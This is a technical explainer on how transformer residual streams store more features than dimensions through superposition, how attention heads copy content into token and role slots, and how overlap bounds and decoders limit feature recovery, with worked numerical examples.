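# Superposition and slots in the residual stream: how one vector holds many features and how attention writes content where it can be found

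## Features, the residual stream and attention

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words). It keeps a list of a few thousand numbers for each token and revises those lists layer by layer until it can compute a prediction of the next token. The running list at each token position is the residual stream. It has to hold the token's identity, its part in the sentence, the language and topic of the text, and whatever the earlier tokens contribute. How many separate pieces of information fit into one list before they interfere with each other? And how does information from one token reach a place in another token's list where later layers can find it? Superposition, the storage of information along overlapping directions, is the leading answer to the first question. Answers to the second depend on attention,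 the mechanism that copies information between tokens, and on an idea of "slots", a term researchers use in two different senses.

### Vectors, directions and overlap

A vector is a list of numbers. A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow, so (2, 3) is the arrow from the origin to the point two units to the right and three units up. A direction is an arrow whose length we ignore, usually by fixing it at 1. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For arrows of length 1, the inner product measures overlap. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, or orthogonal.

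Let $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 1)$ and $c = (0.6, 0.8)$ be three directions. The inner product of $a$ and $b$ is 0, and that of $a$ and $c$ is 0.6. If we store the number 2 along $a$ and the number 3 along $b$, the sum is $2a + 3b = (2, 3)$. Its inner product with $a$ is 2 and with $b$ is 3, so we recover both numbers exactly. If we store the 3 along $c$ instead, the sum is $2a + 3c = (3.8, 2.4)$, and its inner product with $a$ is 3.8. The extra $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$ comes from the number stored along $c$ and is called interference.

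Both stored numbers can still be recovered in this case. Someone who knows both directions can read along $(1, -0.75)$, which is orthogonal to $c$, and get exactly 2. But a plane has room for only two orthogonal directions, and if a third direction is in use, two coordinates can't determine three arbitrary values. Superposition begins when $n$ dimensions hold more than $n$ directions, where the same limit applies.

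### The residual stream

At the start of the computation the stream at each position holds only the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table. In Pythia, a family of openly released research models, the word "The" is token number 510, and *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) traces how the 510th vector of the table becomes the beginning of that token's stream. Every layer then makes two additions. Its attention heads copy information between tokens. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. With $x_i$ for the stream at position $i$, one layer computes

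$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{h} \text{head}_h(x)_i, \qquad x_i'' = x_i' + \text{MLP}(x_i').$$

Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position. Its final vector at any token is therefore the sum of 65 vectors: the embedding, 32 attention outputs and 32 MLP outputs.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of this structure. It describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and carries results between layers. A layer "reads" by multiplying the stream by a matrix and "writes" by adding a vector to it. Because writing is only addition, what one layer writes stays in the stream until another layer cancels it by adding its negative, and the paper reports hints that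 some neurons and heads do this. Layers can also avoid interfering with each other's results by using different subspaces (sets of directions). A single head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

The individual coordinates of the stream are not special in this picture. Rotating every vector in the stream, and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

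Elhage and colleagues also had a reason to expect crowding in the residual stream. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1, and just as many have yet to read from it. This establishes that there is demand for space, but it doesn't show how the model meets that demand. Many of those neurons may write nearly the same thing, or things no later layer uses.

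A read from the residual stream is linear only up to a scaling factor that varies from token to token, because a transformer normalises the vector before each read. It subtracts the average of the coordinates and rescales what remains to a standard size. The subtraction is linear and can be merged into the next matrix, but the rescaling depends on the vector, so the same stored value produces a weaker reading when the rest of the vector is large.

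### What an attention head writes

The MLP never looks beyond its own position, so any information that passes from one token's stream to another's passes through an attention head. At position $i$ the head adds

$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The attention weight $A_{ij}$ is source token $j$'s share of what the head writes at token $i$. The value-output map $W_O W_V$ is a fixed linear map that the head applies to every source vector before adding the result at the destination. The sum runs only over token $i$ and the tokens before it, because these models predict text from left to right.

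The head computes the weights using two more matrices, which turn each stream vector into a query and a key. The inner product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$ gives a raw score. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their total, so the weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Elhage and colleagues stress that the formula separates two jobs. The weights determine which tokens the head copies from, while the value-output map determines what it copies from each token and along which directions it adds the result.

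A tutorial example in *The Token Not Taken* (2026) has a third token whose weights over the first, second and third positions are 0.309, 0.440 and 0.251. Suppose that the value-output map turns the three source vectors into (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The head then adds

$$0.309\,(1,0) + 0.440\,(0,1) + 0.251\,(1,1) = (0.560,\ 0.691)$$

to the stream at the third position. The result carries no label to show which source supplied which part, a loss that matters a good deal once a head writes from several tokens at the same time.

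The architecture limits what a head can copy in two ways. First, a head's internal vectors are much shorter than the stream. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues trained, a typical configuration had 12 heads of 64 dimensions each and a stream of 768, so one head could copy at most 64 of the 768 dimensions. Second, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, a head at layer 3 can draw only on the earlier tokens' streams as they stand at layer 3, so it cannot fetch anything the model works out about those tokens at layer 10.

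### Features and the linear representation hypothesis

A feature is a property of the input whose value the model represents, such as "this text is French". Its feature direction is the vector that the model adds to the representation, scaled by the feature's value, when the feature is present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, put the assumption behind this vocabulary into one line. For an input $x$ with feature values $f_1(x), \dots, f_d(x)$ and directions $w_1, \dots, w_d$,

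$$h(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j(x)\, w_j ,$$

where $h(x)$ is the vector inside the model. This is the linear representation hypothesis. It does not require the directions to be orthogonal, and it puts no ceiling on $d$. If the model has more features than the vector has dimensions, at least two directions must overlap.

Researchers test the hypothesis in two ways, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates with the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...". One is to look for a probe, a linear function of the last token's vector that exceeds some threshold when the subject is plural. The other is to look for a steering vector, which makes "are" more probable relative to "is" when added to the stream. Even in a perfectly linear code, the direction for reading a value (the probe) can differ from the direction for writing it (the steering vector). In the plane above,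 for example, the item stored along $a = (1, 0)$ could be read without interference only along $(1, -0.75)$.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects cases for and against the hypothesis. One instructive case is a small GPT model trained on move records from the board game Othello. Linear probes for distinguishing white stones from black ones in its activations reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 percent. The model did represent the board linearly, but the experimenters had first probed for the stones' color instead of whose stones they were.

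Other cases count against the hypothesis more directly. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle. A circle takes up two dimensions, which contradicts one direction per feature, though it could still be one term in a larger sum. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a linear form for relations that are common in the training text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

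The claim that all features are linear directions therefore looks false. The weaker claim that some are is true but has almost no content, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues propose fixing the model, the layer, the feature, the data and the tolerated error before testing anything. They also want researchers to separate the claim that a feature is linearly readable from the claim that the model uses it to produce its output. A successful probe supports only the first claim. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation (the vector is a weighted sum of directions) from linear accessibility (a linear map can read the values back). A model might have one without the other, and much of the theory of superposition concerns that gap. It seems best, then, to treat the equation as an assumption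 that has to be justified separately for each model and feature.

### Why single neurons mislead

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer. Most neurons do not stand for a single feature, and many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variation for only 5,203 of them, less than 2 percent.

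It is tempting to conclude that the network must be packing in more features than it has neurons. A small example from Shi and colleagues blocks the inference. Put two features on the two axes of a plane, so that neuron 1 shows $f_1$ and neuron 2 shows $f_2$. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, to $w_1 = (0.707, 0.707)$ and $w_2 = (-0.707, 0.707)$. The neurons now show

$$0.707\,(f_1 - f_2) \quad \text{and} \quad 0.707\,(f_1 + f_2),$$

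and each responds to both features. Yet the inner product of $w_1$ and $w_2$ is still 0. With $f_1 = 2$ and $f_2 = 3$ the vector is about $(-0.71, 3.54)$, and its inner products with $w_1$ and $w_2$ return 2 and 3, as clean as before the rotation. Both neurons are polysemantic although nothing overlaps and there is no shortage of room.

The example applies more strongly to the residual stream than to MLP neurons. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives training some reason to align features with neurons. The residual stream has no such function, so its coordinates are especially poor units of analysis. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways a neuron can come to represent several features. For example, correlated features may share a neuron because they usually occur together. Its author still expects superposition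 to account for a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real models, and admits to having no concrete demonstration of the alternatives there.

Whether features are in superposition thus depends on their directions and can't be determined by counting what each neuron responds to. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition with two conditions. Each feature's direction must have a nonzero inner product with at least one other feature's direction in the set, and a single decoder (any rule that computes feature values from the vector) must recover every feature to within a stated error. The rotated pair fails the first condition, while a set of overlapping directions fails the second if no single decoder can recover all its features to within that error.

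### Two senses of "slot"

The other question is how content reaches a place where the model can find it. Researchers call such a place a "slot", and they use the word for places of two sizes.

A token slot is the residual stream at one token position, seen as a place where heads write content for later heads to look up. This usage treats attention as a memory. *ARM* (2026), which proposes a way to shrink that memory, describes the keys and values of past tokens as memory slots. A head compares the current query with the keys and returns a weighted sum of the values. On this view, a text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 token slots.

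A role slot is a set of directions inside one vector that holds whatever fills a given role, such as "first item" or "previous entity". Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) use "slot" in this sense in *Slot Machines*. In a text like "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", they find that the vectors on Bob's tokens carry Bob's trait along one set of directions, the current-entity slot, and Alice's trait along another, the prior-entity slot. The two sets are largely orthogonal, so "tall" has one direction when it describes the current person and a different one when it describes the previous person. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) show why a model might need something like slots. A plain sum of the vectors for 2, 1 and 7 is the same in every order, so to keep the order the model has to join each item to its position, which is called role-filler binding.

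One short text can involve both token slots and role slots. Alice's tokens are token slots, and an attention head can retrieve her trait from them. Bob's tokens are also token slots, and each contains a role slot that holds a copy of Alice's trait. Lookup in a token slot fails when the attention weights land on the wrong position. A role slot fails when its directions overlap too much with others in the same vector, or when no later layer reads from it. Role slots also take up room in the vector. Bogdan and Lindsey worked with 15 traits, and if each trait has its own direction in each of two slots, a single vector needs 30 directions for the traits alone.

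## Fitting more features than dimensions into one vector

Suppose a model has to store $d$ features in a vector with $m$ dimensions, where $d > m$. Some of the feature directions $w_1, \dots, w_d$ must then overlap, and the model needs directions that still let a decoder tell the features apart. The values of $d$ and $m$ determine the minimum overlap, but the harm it causes depends on which features are active at the same time.

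### The definition

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give the formal version of the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt. With $h = \sum_j f_j w_j$ for the stored vector and $\hat f_i$ for the decoder's estimate of feature $i$, the score for that feature is

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - \hat f_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f_i)} .$$

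A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the decoder does no better than always guessing the feature's average. A set of features is in superposition at tolerance $\varepsilon$ if each feature's direction overlaps with others in the set and a single decoder reaches $R_i^2 \ge 1 - \varepsilon$ for every feature.

The score averages over inputs, so a decoder can pass while failing completely on rare ones. Any kind of decoder is allowed. The simplest takes the inner product of $h$ with $w_i$, which for directions of length 1 gives

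$$\langle w_i, h \rangle = f_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \langle w_i, w_j \rangle f_j .$$

The sum on the right is the interference, and only active features contribute to it. A positive overlap raises the reading and a negative one lowers it.

### Three directions in a plane

With $m = 2$ and $d = 3$, we can place the directions 120 degrees apart, at $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (-0.5, 0.866)$ and $w_3 = (-0.5, -0.866)$, so that every pair has inner product $-0.5$. If only feature 1 is active, with value 2, the three readings are 2, −1 and −1. If feature values are never negative, a decoder can replace negative readings with zero. It then returns 2, 0 and 0, which is exactly right. The same holds for either of the other features at any size, so three features fit into two dimensions without error as long as only one is active at a time.

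Now let feature 1 have value 2 and feature 2 have value 1. The vector is $(1.5, 0.866)$ and the readings are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The decoder understates feature 1 and misses feature 2. But only one pair of the three directions can produce this vector with positive values, so a decoder that searches for that pair recovers 2 and 1. When all three features have value 1, the vector is $(0, 0)$, the same as for an input with no active features. No decoder can separate those two cases, as Shi and colleagues point out.

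Whether the triangle counts as superposition therefore depends on the data. Let each feature be 0 or 1, and active independently with probability $p$. The decoder that zeroes negative readings then scores

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{p(1+p)}{2(1-p)},$$

which is 0.972 at $p = 0.05$ and 0.939 at $p = 0.1$. With a tolerance of 0.05 it passes at the lower rate and fails at the higher one. A lookup table over the seven distinct vectors that these yes/no features can produce still passes at $p = 0.1$, with 0.989. At $p = 0.5$ even the best possible decoder reaches only 0.75, because a quarter of all inputs give the zero vector. The directions are the same throughout.

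### Five directions in a plane

Five directions spaced 72 degrees apart form a regular pentagon. Neighbours overlap by $\cos 72° = 0.309$, and the other pairs by $\cos 144° = -0.809$. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the readings going round the pentagon are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Zeroing the negatives is no longer enough, because both neighbours still have a false reading of 0.31. Feature 1's reading rises to 1.31 if one neighbour is also active with value 1, and to 1.62 if both are. It falls to 0.19 if one non-neighbour is active instead. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading would remove the false readings when only one feature is active, but it would also reduce the true reading from 1 to 0.69, which the decoder would have to scale back up.

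The pentagon also loses information that the triangle keeps. If its directions are numbered in order and features 1 and 3 are both set to 1, their sum has length 0.618 and points along $w_2$, exactly like the vector for feature 2 alone at 0.618. If feature values can vary freely, no decoder can tell these two cases apart. With the triangle, a decoder can recover any two active features. If only one feature were ever active, a plane could hold hundreds of directions, since a decoder would only have to check which way the vector points.

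### The least possible overlap

The total squared overlap of any $d$ directions of length 1 has a lower bound, which we can use to check whether there is a better way to place five directions in a plane. To derive the bound, we collect all the inner products in a $d \times d$ table $G$, with $G_{ij} = \langle w_i, w_j \rangle$.

1. Every diagonal entry of $G$ is 1, so the diagonal sums to $d$. The eigenvalues of $G$ (the factors by which it stretches vectors along its own axes) have the same sum.
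2. The directions lie in $m$ dimensions, so at most $m$ of those eigenvalues are nonzero.
3. The squares of all the entries of $G$ add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. With the total fixed at $d$, that sum is smallest when all $m$ eigenvalues equal $d/m$, and it is then $m(d/m)^2 = d^2/m$.
4. The diagonal accounts for $d$ of this, and the rest is overlap between different directions:

$$\sum_{i \ne j} \langle w_i, w_j \rangle^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d^2}{m} - d = \frac{d(d-m)}{m} .$$

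The sum has $d(d-1)$ terms, since it counts each pair twice. The largest term can't be smaller than the average, which gives the Welch bound on the worst pair:

$$\max_{i \ne j} |\langle w_i, w_j \rangle| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}} .$$

The triangle meets both bounds exactly, with a total of $6 \times 0.25 = 1.5$ and a worst overlap of 0.5. For five directions in a plane, the bound on the total is $5 \times 3 / 2 = 7.5$. The pentagon meets it too, since its neighbouring pairs contribute $10 \times 0.0955$ and its other pairs $10 \times 0.6545$. But its worst overlap is 0.81, above the Welch bound of $\sqrt{3/8} = 0.61$. No other arrangement of five directions has a smaller worst overlap, because among any five lines through the origin of a plane, some two are at most $180° / 5 = 36°$ apart, and $\cos 36° = 0.81$. So for some combinations of $d$ and $m$, no arrangement reaches the Welch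 bound.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, note that the total and the worst pair both summarize the same list of overlaps. The total suits questions about average error, and the worst pair suits guarantees that must hold on every input. Neither is enough to show whether an arrangement is usable. For example, four features can be stored in a plane with two along $(1, 0)$ and two along $(0, 1)$. The total squared overlap is then 4, which equals the bound for $d = 4$ and $m = 2$, but a decoder can recover only the sum of the two features that share a direction. Storing the features along $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ also gives a total of 4, because squaring removes the signs of the overlaps. In this arrangement, though, the sign along each axis distinguishes the two features in a pair whenever only one of them is active.

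A designer can also choose how many other features each feature interferes with. Two triangles in separate planes at right angles to each other hold six features in four dimensions. The total squared overlap is 3, again the minimum, but each feature overlaps with only two others. However, the worst overlap is 0.5, compared with the Welch bound of 0.32 for six directions in four dimensions.

Overlap need not be harmful for features that tend to occur together. Suppose two features always have the same value $f$ and share a single dimension, with $w_1 = w_2 = 0.707$. The stored number is $1.414f$, and the reading for either feature is $0.707 \times 1.414f = f$. Half of that reading comes from the feature itself and half from its partner. The reading is exact as long as the two features have the same value, but if one appears alone with value 1, both read as 0.5. Prieto and colleagues call this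 constructive interference and found a milder form of it in small networks trained to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur in Wikipedia passages. In these networks, the presence of "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", which is usually the right adjustment. Spreading directions as far apart as possible is therefore the right goal only for features that are nearly independent.

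### Why high dimensions help

Two random directions are much closer to orthogonal in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions than in a plane. We can make a random direction by flipping a coin to set each of its $m$ coordinates to $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$. The inner product of two such vectors is a sum of $m$ terms, each $+1/m$ or $-1/m$, and most of them cancel, leaving a typical size of $1/\sqrt{m}$. That is 0.71 in a plane but only 1/64, or about 0.016, in 4,096 dimensions, even without choosing the directions carefully.

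Large overlaps also become extremely unlikely. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* uses a standard inequality: the chance that two of these random vectors overlap by more than $\mu$ is at most $2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. There are fewer than $d^2/2$ pairs to worry about. As long as

$$d \le e^{m\mu^2/4},$$

there is some chance that no pair exceeds $\mu$, and so a set of $d$ directions with that property must exist. For 4,096 dimensions the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions with every overlap below 0.1, and about 10 billion with every overlap below 0.15. Doubling the dimension squares the count, so 8,192 dimensions have room for some 780 million directions at the 0.1 limit. The number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

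The formula is conservative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use the exact distribution of overlaps between random directions to calculate a less strict measure, the average feature's largest overlap with any other feature. For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, this is about 0.15. For ten trillion features, it drops below 0.1 once the vector has about 6,000 dimensions, which is within the range of current language models. They argue that careful placement would hardly improve on random placement at these sizes. The Welch bound for 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions is only 0.035, which is far too optimistic because features vastly outnumber dimensions. Alon (2003) proved a more realistic lower bound, which is that keeping every overlap below $\mu$ takes at least on the order of $\log d \,/\, (\mu^2 \log(1/\mu))$ dimensions. The exponential growth in the number of features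 that fit is therefore close to the best that any arrangement can achieve.

### Why directions are not yet usable features

These counts only limit the overlap between pairs of features, but reading one feature picks up interference from all the other active ones. If $k$ other features are active, with values between −1 and 1, and no pair overlaps by more than $\mu$, the interference can reach $k\mu$. For the 28,000 directions with overlaps below 0.1, the error stays below 0.5 when 5 other features are active. With 20, it could approach 2, which is twice the largest value a feature can have.

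To guarantee an error below 0.5 with 20 active features, every overlap would have to stay below 0.025. At that limit the formula guarantees only about 2 directions in 4,096 dimensions, although a perfectly orthogonal set would provide 4,096. Guaranteeing 28,000 directions again would take about 65,000 dimensions. Under this guarantee, having four times as many active features requires sixteen times the width, though other decoders can work with fewer dimensions.

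Interference is much smaller on typical inputs than in the worst case. With random directions, the contributions of 20 active features of size 1 mostly cancel, leaving interference with a typical size of $\sqrt{20}/64$, or about 0.07. This estimate doesn't depend on the number of stored features, but storing more features creates more chances for unusually large interference. About one inactive feature in 3.5 million will read above 0.35, five times the typical size. That almost never happens with 28,000 features, but with 10 billion, nearly 3,000 inactive features would exceed 0.35 at every token.

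Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark shows that features can stay readable even when heavily packed. It has 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Linear probes for the 4,096 most frequent features reached a mean F1 score of 0.974 (F1 combines missed detections and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The features are linear directions by construction, so the result doesn't show whether a language model stores its features this way.

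Near-orthogonality isn't strictly necessary either, as a simplified version of the construction in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows. Let $c_1, c_2, \dots$, $a$ and $b$ be vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other. Store feature $i$ along $c_i + 3a$. Any two of these storage vectors have inner product 9 and squared length 10, so after rescaling to length 1 they overlap by 0.9. Yet reading along $c_i + 3b$ gives exactly 1 for feature $i$ and exactly 0 for every other. Interference depends on the overlap between one feature's reading direction and another's storage direction, so two storage directions can be almost parallel without interfering. The construction needs long vectors, because if reading and storage vectors must all have length 1, keeping errors small requires the features to be close to right angles again.

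### Four meanings of "capacity"

Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that "capacity" can refer to, and confusing them makes compatible results look contradictory. Four of them matter for packing many features into one vector.

| Quantity | What it measures | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Available directions | How many directions fit with every overlap below a limit | Dimension, overlap limit |
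| Share of a dimension | How much of a dimension one feature has to itself | The chosen directions and their lengths |
| Readable features | How many features one decoder recovers to a tolerance | The directions, the data, the decoder, the tolerance |
| Distinguishable messages | How many different vectors a reader can tell apart | Dimension, range and precision of each number |

The share of a dimension comes from Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, who define it as

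$$C_i = \frac{\langle w_i, w_i \rangle^2}{\sum_j \langle w_i, w_j \rangle^2} .$$

A feature's share is 1 if it is at right angles to all others, and Scherlis and colleagues set it to 0 if the model doesn't store the feature. Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity "dimensionality". Each feature's share is $1/(1 + 2 \times 0.25) = 2/3$ in the triangle and $1/2.5 = 2/5$ in the pentagon. Both sets of shares add up to 2, the dimension of the plane. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total never exceeds $m$, and that any division into shares between 0 and 1 that adds up to $m$ is possible. Three features in a plane could also have shares of 1, 1/2 and 1/2, with one feature on its own axis and the other two pointing in opposite directions along the second axis. Since the formula squares the overlaps, two features stored along the same direction also get 1/2 each, although no decoder can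 separate them.

The definition of superposition concerns readable features. Shi and colleagues define the packing degree as the largest number of features that one decoder can recover, divided by $m$. For the triangle with yes/no features and a tolerance of 0.05, the packing degree is 3/2 when each feature is active on 5 percent of inputs. At 50 percent it is 0, because no decoder recovers any of the three features within that tolerance, although the shares are 2/3 in both cases.

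A single number with unlimited digits could hold any amount of information, so counting the messages a vector can hold requires a limit on precision. For example, storing the digits 2 and 7 along the one-dimensional "directions" 10 and 1 gives 27, from which a decoder can read both digits. With enough precision, a hundred digits would fit in the same way. If each coordinate instead lies between $-R$ and $R$, and values closer together than $\delta$ look the same, then $m$ coordinates distinguish at most $(1 + 2R/\delta)^m$ messages. With $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a vector of 4,096 coordinates can carry about 31,000 bits. That is too few for arbitrary combinations of 40,000 yes/no features, but specifying which 20 of 28,000 features are active takes only about 234 bits. For sparse features, interference begins long before the vector runs out of precision.

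## Reading packed features back and computing with them

How much damage interference does depends on the decoder, and two features stored in a single number are enough to show the difference.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues take two features, each independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. They store one along the direction $1$ and the other along $-1$, so the vector is the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A thresholding decoder assigns a positive $h$ to feature 1 and a negative $h$ to feature 2, so $\hat f_1 = \max(0, h)$ and $\hat f_2 = \max(0, -h)$. The best linear decoder is $\hat f_1 = p + h/2$ and $\hat f_2 = p - h/2$. At $p = 0.05$, the two decoders return the following values.

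| $f_1, f_2$ | Probability | $h$ | Thresholding decoder | Best linear decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| 1, 0 | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.55, −0.45 |
| 0, 1 | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 | −0.45, 0.55 |
| 1, 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.05, 0.05 |

The thresholding decoder fails only in the last row, where the two features cancel and it reports neither. Each feature's average squared error is therefore $p^2$. Since a yes/no feature has variance $p(1-p)$, the score is

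$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p},$$

or about 95 percent at $p = 0.05$, and it approaches 100 percent as the features become rarer.

The linear decoder explains at most 50 percent of the variance in $f_1$. If each feature has variance $v$, then $h$ has variance $2v$ and its covariance with $f_1$ is $v$, so the explained share is $v^2/(v \cdot 2v) = 1/2$ at every $p$. Making the features rarer doesn't help because the linear decoder errs even when only one feature is active. Any slope that raises the estimate of $f_1$ when feature 1 is active lowers it by the same amount when feature 2 is active. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing from a vector.

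Packing should also give a lower error than storing one feature and dropping the other. The thresholding decoder's total error over both features is $2p^2 = 0.005$. Storing only feature 1 and always answering 0 for feature 2 gives an error of $p = 0.05$, ten times as much, and packing has the lower error for any $p$ below 1/2. A fairer baseline answers with the average $p$ for the dropped feature. Its error is $p(1-p) = 0.0475$, so packing has the lower error only for $p$ below 1/3. The linear decoder's total error on the packed code is also exactly $p(1-p)$, so packing the second feature gives no gain with linear decoding.

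The 50 percent cap is one case of a general rule. For $d$ uncorrelated features of equal variance in $m$ dimensions, Shi and colleagues show that every linear decoder leaves at least a fraction $1 - m/d$ of the total variance unexplained. With 28,000 such features in 4,096 dimensions, a linear decoder explains at most about 15 percent of the variance.

### Signal, cross-talk and residual

A linear decoder reads feature $i$ by taking the inner product of the vector with a reading direction $v_i$, which need not equal the storage direction $w_i$. Let $\xi$ stand for whatever the vector contains besides the listed features. The reading then splits into three parts:

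$$\langle v_i, h \rangle = \underbrace{\langle v_i, w_i \rangle f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \ne i} \langle v_i, w_j \rangle f_j}_{\text{cross-talk}} + \underbrace{\langle v_i, \xi \rangle}_{\text{residual}} .$$

A good choice of $v_i$ can reduce cross-talk (interference), but it often makes the residual larger. The interference-free reading direction $(1, -0.75)$ from the earlier example has length 1.25, so it picks up 25 percent more of any noise spread evenly over the plane than a unit-length direction would.

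For random directions of length 1 and $k$ active features of size 1, the cross-talk is typically about $\sqrt{k/m}$. In 4,096 dimensions, this gives $\sqrt{50/4096} = 0.11$ with 50 active features and $\sqrt{1000/4096} = 0.49$ with 1,000.

Suppose the vector stores 28,000 yes/no features and a decoder marks a feature as active when its reading exceeds 0.5. With 50 features active, an inactive feature crosses the threshold only if its cross-talk is at least 4.5 times the typical size. About three in a million do, or about one false positive every twelve tokens. With 1,000 features active, about 16 percent of the inactive ones cross the threshold, so the decoder detects some 4,200 false features along with about 840 of the 1,000 true ones.

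At 50 active features, the thresholding decoder explains more than 99 percent of the variance, while linear decoders can explain at most 15 percent. The two differ only in the final threshold. Each feature is active on fewer than 2 inputs in 1,000, so its variance is only about 0.002, while the squared cross-talk is about 0.012. Small errors on thousands of inactive features therefore add up to a very low score for a linear decoder, but a threshold sets nearly all of them to zero. This also explains how the linear probes in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark could do so well on heavily packed features, because their F1 score is computed from yes/no decisions, which already include a threshold.

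The same reasoning gives a rough limit on simultaneous activity. Among $d$ readings the largest cross-talk is about $\sqrt{2 \ln d}$ times the typical size, and keeping it below 0.5 requires $m \ge 8k \ln d$. With 28,000 stored features, a vector of 4,096 dimensions can have about 50 active at once. With 10 billion stored features, the number drops only to about 22. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, show that 0.5 isn't the best threshold. Inactive features vastly outnumber active ones, so the largest false reading strays further from 0 than the weakest true reading falls below 1, and the threshold should sit higher. Their formula for the width is

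$$m \approx k\left(\sqrt{2 \ln k} + \sqrt{2 \ln (d-k)}\right)^2,$$

which raises the limit from about 50 active features to about 70. It is exact only in the limit of very large $k$ and $d$, and it assumes random directions and random combinations of active features.

### How much width each decoder needs

Cross-talk is worse when the active features are chosen adversarially than when they are chosen at random. If the 50 active features, out of 28,000, are the ones whose directions overlap most with that of one inactive feature, each overlap is about 0.05. Together they produce a false reading of about 2.5 for the inactive feature, more than twenty times the typical cross-talk. With adversarial choices, cross-talk grows in proportion to $k$ instead of $\sqrt{k}$.

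*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* bounds how wide a vector must be for one linear map to read every combination of $k$ active features to within a fixed error $\varepsilon$. Keeping the overlap between any two feature directions below $\varepsilon/k$ is enough, and random directions achieve that at a width of order $k^2 \log d$. The paper also proves a lower bound of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(d/k)$, so no design can do much better.

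Because the reading directions may differ from the storage directions, the proof of the lower bound uses the matrix of products $\langle v_i, w_j \rangle$ between them. This matrix has rank at most $m$, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1. If $m$ is too small, then by a theorem of Alon's, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair whose product has magnitude above $\varepsilon/k$. Turán's theorem about graphs then implies that there are enough of these interfering pairs for some reading direction to interfere with at least $2k$ features. At least $k$ of those products have the same sign, and activating the corresponding $k$ features pushes the error past $\varepsilon$.

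Sparse-recovery decoders need far less width. They search for the simplest set of feature values that reproduces the vector. Basis pursuit, the best-known method, picks the set whose absolute values have the smallest sum. For the three directions in a plane at 120 degrees, every set of values that produces the vector $(1.5, 0.866)$ has the form $(2+t,\ 1+t,\ t)$. If the values can't be negative, their sum $3 + 3t$ is smallest at $t = 0$, and the decoder returns the correct answer $(2, 1, 0)$. With suitable directions, basis pursuit recovers every combination of $k$ active features exactly at a width of order $k \log(d/k)$. For typical combinations of non-negative features, Li and colleagues cite a width of about $2k \ln(d/k)$.

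| Decoder | Combinations it must handle | Growth of the width | Width for 50 active of 28,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | All | $k^2 \log d$ | 28,000, one per feature |
| Linear map, then threshold | Nearly all, if random | $k \log d$ | 2,700 to 4,100 |
| Sparse recovery | All (the width at right is for typical ones) | $k \log(d/k)$ | About 630 |

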